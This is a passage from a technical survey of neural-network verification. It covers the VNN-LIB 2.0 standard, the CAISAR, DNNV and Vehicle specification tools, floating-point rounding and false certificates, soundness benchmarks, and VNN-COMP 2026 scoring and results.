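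ONNX itself presents a harder problem because the meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on a separate ONNX network file, whereas an SMT-LIB query contains everything a solver needs. ONNX has no formal semantics, and new releases keep changing it. A working group began to define the meaning of part of ONNX in 2024 but, according to Roy and colleagues, has announced no release date.

Their solution is a *network theory*, a list of what VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. A network theory has to specify:

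- the available number types and the values in each;
- what counts as a tensor and as a network;
- how to refer to the output of a node;
- when two networks have the same structure;
- the function that each node output computes;
- how comparison and arithmetic work on each number type.

Roy and colleagues define the whole query language in terms of this list. If a new ONNX release adds a number type, someone has to update the network theory but not VNN-LIB. The `real` type works the same way, through a network theory in which every number is real.

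A solver reads the ONNX version from the network file and uses the matching theory. If a query involves two files with different ONNX versions, the solver should return an error. A developer who wants to compare an old network with a recently exported copy may have to convert one of them first.

VNN-LIB has also been formalised in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which helps rule out contradictions and ambiguities in the standard itself. The formalisation does not define what an ONNX file computes. Until someone writes a formal semantics for ONNX, solver developers have no exact definition to use for that part of the network theory.

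### Adoption in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the language, 1.0 and 2.0. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that developers could handle most of the 2.0 benchmarks, and that tools fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

A good score in the main track therefore does not show that a tool can read version 2.0. Better evidence comes from the four benchmarks with no 1.0 version, which contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. The table lists every tool that settled at least one of these instances. The totals include the two ACAS Xu benchmarks described earlier.

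| Tool | Adaptive cruise control (50) | Smart turn (50) | All four benchmarks (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 49 | – | 139 |
| CORA | – | – | 79 |
| NNV | 19 | – | 69 |
| n2v | 39 | – | 39 |

Only six of the 13 entrants appear in the table. Some of the others did not enter these benchmarks, and SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the two benchmarks shown separately, but the full names suggest that the cruise-control benchmark uses nonlinear constraints and the smart-turn one has several kinds of input. The teams behind PyRAT and n2v entered every benchmark, but neither tool settled any smart-turn instance. All 50 of them have counterexamples, so the results don't show how well the tools can prove such properties.

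The tools also disagreed on the cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have received both answers. The organisers penalised none of the three tools, which their rules allow when a counterexample breaks the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

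Teams adopting the standard no longer have to write their own parser, because its developers provide a shared one in C++ that can also be called from Python and Julia. Version 2.0 also defines standard commands for running solvers, including `supports`, which lists the kinds of query a solver accepts. A developer can therefore adopt the new version without supporting every feature. The VNN-LIB Solver Database installs each registered solver, runs `supports` and records the output. For 2027, the competition's organisers aim to use only version 2.0 and its standard commands.

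### DNNV and Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a language for exchanging queries between programs. Its queries refer to tensor elements one at a time, and the user has to negate the property by hand. DNNV, Vehicle and CAISAR offer higher-level languages in which the user states what should be true, and the platform generates the queries.

David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer introduced DNNV in 2021. Its users write properties in a small language based on Python. The running example is roughly

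```
Forall(x, Implies(-1 <= x <= 1, N(x) <= 2.5))
```

where `N` is a name that the user links to an ONNX file when starting the program. DNNV reverses the property, breaks it into simpler queries if necessary, and converts the network and the queries into the format of the chosen verifier.

DNNV's *Usage* lists BaB, ERAN, Marabou, MIPVerify, Neurify and nnenum among its verifiers. The user selects one with a command-line option and can try another without rewriting the property. Some options change the network to suit the verifier. For BaB, a branch-and-bound tool, DNNV can replace max pooling with ReLUs. The new network computes the same function as the original in exact arithmetic, but the proof is about the new network, and the extra ReLUs may slow verification.

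Vehicle lets users write specifications in a typed functional language, where they can define their own functions and use the units of the original problem. It can translate a specification into queries for Marabou, into a loss function that trains the network to satisfy the property, or into Agda. The Agda version lets an engineer use the verified property in a proof about the whole system. That proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, and Vehicle can verify only networks that Marabou can handle.

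Alberti and colleagues argue that a high-level language must be expressive and work with many verifiers. In developing their platform, CAISAR, they put particular effort into this broad compatibility with verifiers.

### An example in CAISAR

CAISAR is an open-source platform from CEA-List, the French institute that also develops PyRAT. It extends Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and uses Why3's specification language, WhyML.

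The example below compares the small network with the compressed copy from the section on equivalence, which stores the first neuron's weights as 0.95 instead of 1. It requires the two outputs to differ by at most 0.125 on every input in the square:

```
goal copy_stays_close:
  let original = Model.read_model "small.onnx" in
  let copy = Model.read_model "compressed.onnx" in
  let one = (1.0:t) in
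  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < 2 -> .- one .<= x[i] .<= one) ->
    let gap = (original @@ x)[0] .- (copy @@ x)[0] in
    .- delta .<= gap .<= delta
```

The symbol `@@` applies a network to an input, and operators with a dot work on floating-point numbers. The user specifies what should hold and does not have to describe a counterexample. VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this property because it involves two networks.

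CAISAR translates the specification in four steps:

1. It loads both networks, fills in the constants and replaces the statement about every `i` with separate bounds on `x[0]` and `x[1]`.
2. It looks for operations that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express. Here it finds the two uses of `@@` and the subtraction.
3. It builds a new network that passes the same inputs to both originals and subtracts one output from the other.
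4. It writes a query about the new network's single output and sends both files to the verifiers that the user has chosen.

This automates the workaround that LinearizeNN's designers applied by hand. The same steps can handle a network that feeds its output into another, or one that appears several times in a formula.

CAISAR supports nine tools. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum analyse neural networks, while SAVer analyses support vector machines. cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo are general-purpose solvers. The ninth, AIMOS, is a testing tool according to CAISAR's changelog, so passing its tests does not prove that a property holds.

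CAISAR cannot translate everything that WhyML can express. It does not support statements about vectors of unknown length, and it does not directly support formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". It also avoids turning if-then-else expressions into network nodes, because few verifiers accept the corresponding ONNX operator.

### What translation costs

Alberti and colleagues measured the effect of these rewrites on the ACAS Xu properties. The networks use rescaled numbers, while the original properties use feet, radians and feet per second. Property 1, for instance, limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. Rescaling subtracts about 7.52 and divides by about 373.95, so the limit in a conventional property file is about 3.99, which an engineer reading the file cannot easily check.

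CAISAR lets the user write the rescaling formulas into the specification and state the limit as 1,500. It then adds the rescaling to the network as extra nodes. The team ran four verifiers on ten properties, first with conventional files and then with the rewritten networks. One of the verifiers was maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, which accepts more ONNX operators than the main program.

| Verifier | Correct answers, conventional files | Correct answers, rewritten networks | Failures on the rewritten networks |
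|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 8 timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | Did not support a required operator |
| maraboupy | 7 | 0 | 6 timeouts, 4 false counterexamples |

The rewritten queries are equivalent to the originals, yet every verifier settled fewer of them. One reason is that CAISAR handles each input as a separate one-element tensor, then joins them back together. Verifiers are generally faster with a few large tensors than with many small ones. A known fault in nnenum's ONNX parser caused its crashes.

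The false counterexamples are more serious than the timeouts. maraboupy also reported one for property 10 in the conventional form, although Marabou itself proved that property. Alberti and colleagues suggest that this may be due to number types, since CAISAR writes specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. They told Marabou's developers about a related inconsistency between the two interfaces. CAISAR exposed the errors by sending the same property to several verifiers.

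Verifying a translated model can also be much slower than using a specialised tool. CAISAR can convert a support vector machine into a neural network and send it to PyRAT. On ten robustness questions about handwritten digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as the specialised tool SAVer but took 350 to 550 times as long, at about 20 seconds per question. SAVer can check only robustness, but the converted model can be checked for other properties too.

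### Properties that no solver settled

Alberti and colleagues also tested a pair of specifications involving two networks. In the first, one network's output becomes the other's input, and the final label must stay the same when the original input changes by up to 0.01. maraboupy rejected the property, most likely because it found a counterexample, while nnenum and PyRAT both reached the one-hour limit. The second was a comparison like the one above, with a permitted difference of 0.125 and five inputs, and every verifier they tried timed out on it.

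CAISAR could therefore express the comparison and translate it correctly, but the user still had no answer. The verifiers received one merged network, with no indication that its two halves were meant to be similar.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can pass on that information when the two networks have the same structure. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT proved most of the true properties in isomorphic_acasxu, which exists only in version 2.0. These results are not directly comparable with CAISAR's, because the networks and properties differ and CAISAR's published tests did not include α,β-CROWN. A fair test would give the same verifier the same pair of networks twice, once merged and once as separate declarations.

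## What a verdict guarantees

Even when a query captures exactly what the developer wants, an unsat answer may not prove that the property holds for the deployed program. One reason is that many verifiers ignore the rounding in computer arithmetic.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision (`float32`) keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near one million, neighbouring `float32` numbers are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000.03 rounds to 1,000,000. In this arithmetic,

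$$(0.03 + 1{,}000{,}000) - 1{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad 0.03 + (1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000) = 0.03.$$

The order of the operations therefore changes the result.

Rounding can break a property that a verifier has proved. Suppose a classifier takes one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and gives its two labels the scores $x + 0.01$ and $x$, so the first label always wins. If one layer adds a million to both scores and the next layer subtracts it, the scores stay the same in exact arithmetic, but `float32` rounds them to multiples of 1/16. At $x = 0.52$, both scores become 0.5 and the labels tie.

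Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. If the exact upper bound on an output lies just above the permitted limit, a rounded calculation may put it just below. A tool can avoid this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or by computing with exact fractions. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna, like the leading verifiers, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which greatly reduces the errors in its bounds but does not remove them. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user who declares the type `real` accepts the remaining risk.

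PyRAT's developers make a stronger claim, "floating-point soundness on CPU", in their description of the tool in the report by Ladner and colleagues. They do not claim this for GPUs, which PyRAT uses for larger networks. They also do not specify whether the claim covers rounding in the deployed network as well as in PyRAT's own calculations.

### False certificates from a verified program

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters in practice. The program under test certifies local robustness, computes in exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. It uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast the winning label's lead over another label can change as the input moves. If the lead at $x$ is $m(x)$, the program certifies every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ when

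$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon$$

for every other label. In the earlier two-label example, the first label leads by 0.6 at $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $L$ is 2. The program would therefore certify any straight-line distance below 0.3.

Murray first looked for false certificates of any kind and collected 30 for each of three image classifiers. All involved distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter. A search over ordinary images found none at the distances normally used for these classifiers, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check by a comfortable margin.

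The results changed when Murray assumed that an adversary controls the weights. For the digit classifier, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it, much as in the one-input example above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, because adding a fixed number to a neuron does not affect them, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The table shows how many false certificates the search found for this classifier and two others with similar changes.

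| Dataset | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

Murray's own certifier also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs at any input within the certified distance, and it requires the lead to exceed $L\epsilon$ by enough to cover that error. It rejects every certificate that the search refuted, and it rejects few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. Running the network at higher precision before deployment can recover most of those valid certificates. The method works for fully connected networks with activations that need no rounding, such as ReLU, but not for sigmoid. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program used in the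 experiments is separate, unverified Python code.

Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for a normally trained network at the usual distances, but a serious one when the weights come from an untrusted source. Complete verifiers may be more vulnerable to it than this certifier, because their tight bounds leave less room for error. Murray notes that other researchers had already found false certificates from such tools.

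### Counterexamples on the borderline

Rounding also makes some sat answers doubtful. In the small network, $y$ never exceeds 2, so the property $y \le 2.00005$ holds. But if a judge allows an output error of 0.0001, the input $(1, 0)$ counts as a violation, because it gives $y = 2$, which is only 0.00005 below the limit. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed such tolerances, so the organisers could in principle have had to accept both unsat, which is correct for the original property, and $(1, 0)$, which is a valid counterexample with the tolerance.

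Allowing errors in the inputs causes a similar problem. The input $(1.00003, 0)$ breaks the property because it gives $y = 2.00006$, but it lies just outside the permitted square.

Since 2026 the organisers have checked inputs with no tolerance. They then run the network on the submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. The answer earns full points if the output meets the counterexample condition to within 0.0001, but it overturns other tools' unsat answers only if the output meets the condition exactly. The table applies these rules to the small network.

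| Property | Submitted input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y \le 1.5$ | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | Accepted, and overturns unsat |
| $y \le 2.00005$ | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | Accepted, but cannot overturn unsat |
| $y \le 2.00005$ | $(1.00003, 0)$ | 2.00006 | Rejected |

The organisers kept some tolerance for outputs because a genuine counterexample near the limit can fail in the reference run. ONNX Runtime may add numbers in a different order from the verifier and get a slightly different result.

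A credited sat answer in the competition therefore doesn't always mean that the property is false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline ruling can depend on the software and hardware. Fixing the version makes the ruling reproducible, but another implementation might still give a different one.

Developers can avoid most borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter property, such as $y \le 2.499$ when they need $y \le 2.5$. This works only if the margin is larger than the rounding error. In the one-input classifier, rounding can move a score by about 0.03, so a margin of 0.001 would be too small.

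### Planted counterexamples

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug. Competition organisers usually discover a false unsat when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the mistake can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023, when Marabou reported that every property in the vision transformer benchmark held. No other tool could refute any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

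SoundnessBench tests verifiers on properties that its designers know to be false. They build each false property as follows:

1. They take an input and its correct label, then pick a random point within the permitted distance and a wrong label for it.
2. They train the network to give that point the wrong label, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
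3. During the same training, they attack the network repeatedly and teach it to resist.
4. They run a stronger attack on the finished network. They discard the property if this attack finds a counterexample, or if the planted point has not become one.

Resistance to attacks matters because an easily found counterexample would end the run before the verifier reached the code the benchmark is meant to test.

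The second and third steps conflict, since one teaches the network to make a mistake and the other teaches it to make none nearby. To stabilise training, the team kept several recent attacks on each input instead of only the newest. They planted no mistake for half of the inputs, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

The published benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A tool that passes may still contain bugs, because the benchmark covers only robustness properties and the operations in those 26 networks.

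VNN-COMP uses its own version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in the 2025 version was false, so any unsat answer indicated a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each received credit for proving 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so the best tools can find most of the hidden points. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. These penalties were not necessarily for false proofs, because the competition counts wrong answers together with sat answers that lack a valid counterexample.

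A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, can expose errors in both directions. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, encoded 100 random logic puzzles as networks after making sure that exactly half had a solution, so the correct answer is known for every instance. In 2026, SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it and CORA received one, but the cause is again uncertain.

### Comparing bounds with sample runs

ACT tests its computed bounds for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results fall within them. Any result outside the bounds proves that they are wrong.

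Suppose a programmer leaves out the constant in the upper line for an unstable neuron, so that the tool uses $z/2$ instead of $z/2 + 1$. On the small network, the faulty tool computes

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} \;=\; x_1 \;\le\; 1,$$

and wrongly concludes that $y \le 1.5$ holds. A run on $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$ and exposes the error. So does any other input with $y > 1$, and about 31 per cent of the square consists of such inputs. A few random samples would almost certainly catch this bug.

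The check takes little compute, but it can miss an error that affects only rare inputs. It also does not detect bugs outside the bound computation, such as a search that skips a case. ACT still received ten penalties at VNN-COMP 2026, though the competition report does not give the cause.

### Proofs that another program can check

A *proof certificate* is a record that lets a separate program confirm an unsat answer without repeating the search. For the property $y \le 2.5$, the earlier branch-and-bound proof had three final cases. A certificate could list those cases and show how to combine the limits on the inputs in each one:

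| Case | What is known about $y$ | Combination of input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | $y \le \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ of $x_1 \le 1$ plus $\tfrac{1}{2}$ of $-x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| First active, second inactive | $y = x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 \le 1$ plus $x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| Both active | $y = 2x_1$ | 2 times $x_1 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |

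The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that the statements about $y$ follow from the network, and that the sums are correct. These checks don't depend on why the verifier used these splits or how it found the multipliers. The checker can therefore be a small program that people can inspect or verify, whereas a full verifier contains a lot of complex code.

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can find them with fast, rounded arithmetic. The checker then repeats only the final sums with exact fractions. If rounding makes a multiplier slightly worse, the bound is a little looser but still valid.

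Certificates take time and storage, because the verifier has to record every final case. A search that ends with a million cases and needs 1,000 multipliers for each would produce 8 gigabytes of data at 8 bytes per number, all of which the checker has to read. Developers also have to build proof production into each verifier, and Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods each work only with a specific verifier. Marabou can already produce proofs, and VNN-COMP's organisers describe requiring certificates for unsat answers as a longer-term goal.

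A certificate protects against bugs in the search but not against a mismatch between the proof and the deployed network. If the checker assumes exact arithmetic, it will accept proofs that rounding can invalidate. Murray's false certificates came from a program that was formally verified. A checker also needs a precise definition of the query, and Roy and colleagues say that the lack of one in VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered work on certificates.

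### Ranges found by sampling

SobolBox can return a wrong unsat even when its code has no bugs, because it estimates the range of outputs by sampling. The estimate is an *under-approximation*: it lies inside the true range and may be too narrow. If SobolBox had found outputs only up to 1.4 in the small network, it would wrongly return unsat for $y \le 1.5$.

SobolBox nevertheless did well at VNN-COMP 2026, receiving credit for 204 unsat answers and only two penalties. But 203 of those answers came from benchmarks whose properties let at most five inputs vary, few enough for a sampling method to cover the input set fairly well. The record is therefore weak evidence of how SobolBox would perform on images with thousands of inputs.

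The image-generation benchmark, cGAN, also shows how an unproved answer can earn full points. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of its 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unsettled. SobolBox received credit for nine unsat answers. The ninth appears to be for the unsettled property, for which no tool had a counterexample to disprove SobolBox's answer.

### Guarantees about random inputs

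NNV3's *conformal* mode also relies on sampling, but it comes with a precise statistical guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues describe the method:

1. NNV trains a simpler *surrogate* model to imitate the network.
2. It draws a fresh set of random inputs, called the calibration set, and measures how far the surrogate's output is from the network's on each one.
3. It uses one of the largest errors to enlarge the surrogate's reachable set.
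4. It checks the enlarged set against the property, as it would in an ordinary star-set analysis.

The team tested this on three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, a small object detector. Each test used 9,230 calibration inputs, took 111 to 132 seconds, and returned unsat.

With 99.9 per cent confidence, the calibration set is good enough for the enlarged set to have 99.9 per cent *coverage*, meaning that a new input drawn in the same way has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set.

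The number 9,230 is consistent with using the second-largest error as the limit. That limit has the required coverage if at least two of the calibration errors are among the worst 0.1 per cent of all possible errors. The chance that fewer than two are is

$$0.999^{9230} + 9230 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9229} \approx 0.0009994,$$

which is just under 0.1 per cent. With 9,229 inputs it would be just over. Raising the coverage to 99.99 per cent at the same confidence would take about ten times as many inputs.

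The confidence level applies to each calibration set separately. If a developer checked all 72 properties in the benchmark with separate calibration sets, the chance that at least one result had less coverage than guaranteed could be 7 per cent.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random. In the small network, about 99.92 per cent of inputs drawn uniformly from the square produce outputs between 0 and 1.997. A conformal analysis could therefore use this range to return unsat for $y \le 1.998$. Yet the gradient attack described earlier reaches $(1, 0)$, where $y = 2$, in two steps. The guarantee is still correct because random draws would rarely land near that point.

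Inputs in ordinary use can also follow a different distribution from the sampled ones. If the calibration inputs were made by changing each pixel independently, but a real camera produces streaks or blur, the 99.9 per cent figure may not hold for the camera's images.

Tumlin and colleagues argue for the method as a compromise between sound analysis, which may never finish on a large network, and testing, which gives no guarantee. The time it takes depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, rather than on the number of unstable neurons, and it works with any architecture. They have also used it on networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray, which exact methods cannot handle.

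Their case is weaker for TinyYOLO itself, because some tools can analyze it soundly, even if NNV may not be able to. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties with a method designed to be sound, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each.

Users also need to know which method produced an answer. In NNV3, a single conformal step makes the final result probabilistic, even if every other step is sound. VNN-COMP's results list sound and probabilistic answers alike as unsat.

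## How the tools compare in competitions and direct tests

VNN-COMP is the most useful comparison of the tools, because the organisers run all of them on the same questions. Its ranking depends heavily on the scoring rules and on which benchmarks each tool can handle.

### How VNN-COMP works

Each team submits its tool with scripts that install and run it, and the organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines. Teams choose from three machine types that cost about the same. One has 8 virtual processors and a GPU, another has 32 and a newer GPU, and the third has 64 and no GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used the 32-processor machine, while nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

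A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, and its designer sets a time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark should total at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, and adjust the limits to compensate.

Tools get no bonus for speed. On one easy ACAS Xu instance, ACT took 1.1 seconds, PyRAT 1.2, α,β-CROWN 1.6, NNV 19 and SobolBox 67, and all five earned the same number of points.

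Each team chooses its tool's settings and can use different ones for each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to choose the settings before the organisers published the final test instances. NNV's developers adapt their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning.

Many of VNN-COMP's organisers also develop competing tools. Its website lists the general chairs as Taylor Johnson, who works on NNV and n2v, and Stanley Bak, who works on nnenum and Vibecheck. Developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple hold other posts, but neither leader of the α,β-CROWN team is listed. Outsiders can check the scores, because the organisers publish the result files and the scoring scripts.

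### What one wrong answer costs

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and add up the scores. Suppose three tools attempt a benchmark with 20 instances:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 150 | 100.0 |
| B | 19 | 1 | 190 − 150 = 40 | 26.7 |
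| C | 8 | 0 | 80 | 53.3 |

Tool B solves the most instances but finishes last. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average only if the guess has more than a 93.75 per cent chance of being right.

α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench instances in 2026 but received one penalty, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53 without a penalty and won the benchmark with 530 points.

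The effect of an error on a tool's score also depends on the size of the benchmark. One wrong answer lowers the score by about 1.4 on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, but reduces it to zero on cersyve, which has 12. A negative total counts as zero, so any further errors on that benchmark have no effect.

Because scores are scaled to the best tool, one tool's result can also change the other tools' scores. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for all 200 instances, a result that is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. α,β-CROWN solved 123, so it scored 61.5 instead of the 100 it would have scored without ACT.

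### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The regular track, called the main track in earlier sections, had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table combines the scores that Ladner and colleagues report with each tool's coverage. "Entered" is the number of benchmarks the developers say they entered, and the next column is the number in which the tool solved at least one instance. For nnenum, the "Entered" figure includes two benchmarks that its developers don't list but for which it has results. The percentage is the share of instances the tool solved across all the benchmarks it entered.

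| Place | Tool | Score | Entered | Solved at least one | Instances solved | Share of entered | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 24 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 24 | 24 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 24 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 24 | 22 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 24 | 19 | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
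| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 17 | 13 | 1,776 | 64% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 11 | 2,048 | 85% | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 24 | 20 | 1,677 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 24 | 16 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 14 | 11 | 1,558 | 60% | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 14 | 12 | 1,378 | 60% | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 11 | 11 | 559 | 31% | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 17 | 4 | 254 | 10% | 955 |

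α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are far ahead of the rest. The gap between third and fourth place is much smaller, and penalties explain it. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances but received 86 penalties there, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If the tool had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

Agate's score is a poor measure of how well its method works. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made the tool output invalid counterexamples and that he has since fixed it.

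The next table shows how many instances each tool solved in each regular benchmark. It covers the report's main toolboxes that entered, plus Vibecheck and SuperSimple. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA | n2v | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 177 | 184 | 118 | 183 | 92 |
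| cersyve (12) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| cGAN (21) | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 1 | – |
| Challenging certified training (60) | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 3 | – | 4 | – | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 105 | – | 32 | – | 33 |
| Collins remaining life (62) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 45 | 62 | 62 | – |
| CORA image classifiers (180) | 152 | 152 | 150 | 151 | 104 | 140 | 145 | 22 | 147 |
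| Distribution shift (72) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 57 | 72 | 72 | – | 61 |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 15 |
| LSNC-ReLU (80) | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| MalBeWare (150) | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 136 | 126 | 60 | 87 | 149 |
| MetaRoom (100) | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 96 | 52 | – |
| ml4acopf (69) | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 19 | – | 16 | – | 17 |
| NN4Sys (194) | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 31 | – | 37 | 22 | 26 |
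| Relusplitter (120) | 120 | 120 | 94 | 108 | 57 | – | 33 | – | 52 |
| safeNLP (1,080) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 899 | 897 | 805 | 841 | 823 |
| SAT ReLU (100) | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 50 | 99 | 50 | 31 | 65 |
| SoundnessBench (60) | 59 | 53 | 21 | 27 | – | 14 | 14 | – | 11 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 90 | – | 35 | – | 35 |
| TLLVerifyBench (32) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 20 | 31 | 12 | 14 | – |
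| Traffic signs (45) | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| VGG-16 (18) | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vision transformers (200) | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | – | – | 20 | – | – |
| YOLO (72) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 | – | – | – | – | 8 |

The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with a sign function, which outputs only whether a value is positive or negative. The tools found up to 36 counterexamples, but none proved any property.

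The challenging certified training benchmark consists of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on each candidate property for up to 1,000 seconds, then chose 60 properties that covered a range of difficulty, including 18 on which the tool had timed out. This selection put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, but it still solved more of the properties than any other tool.

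The extended track had 245 instances in six benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved them all and scored the maximum of 600, followed by Vibecheck with 574, PyRAT with 478, NNV with 271.3, n2v with 178 and CORA with 158. Four of the benchmarks, covered in earlier sections, exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The other two were easier for the tools that could handle them. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each solved all 39 instances of the traffic-sign detection benchmark. The Collins Aerospace benchmark uses a network with about 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its properties, so it doesn't test whether they can prove properties of a network that size.

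### Coverage and strength

A tool can have a low total because it is weak or because it accepts few kinds of network. Bright, from the University of Kent, has a low total because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It scored 1,000.5 on the 11 benchmarks it entered, and PyRAT scored 995.4 on the same 11. PyRAT placed third overall, four places above Bright, because of the 13 benchmarks that Bright did not enter. That gap means very little for a developer with an ordinary ReLU classifier.

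NNV and CORA show the same effect. On the 13 benchmarks where CORA solved at least one problem, CORA scored 1,055.5 and NNV scored 922.9. NNV finished ahead overall because it gained another 226.6 points on seven benchmarks where CORA had no score.

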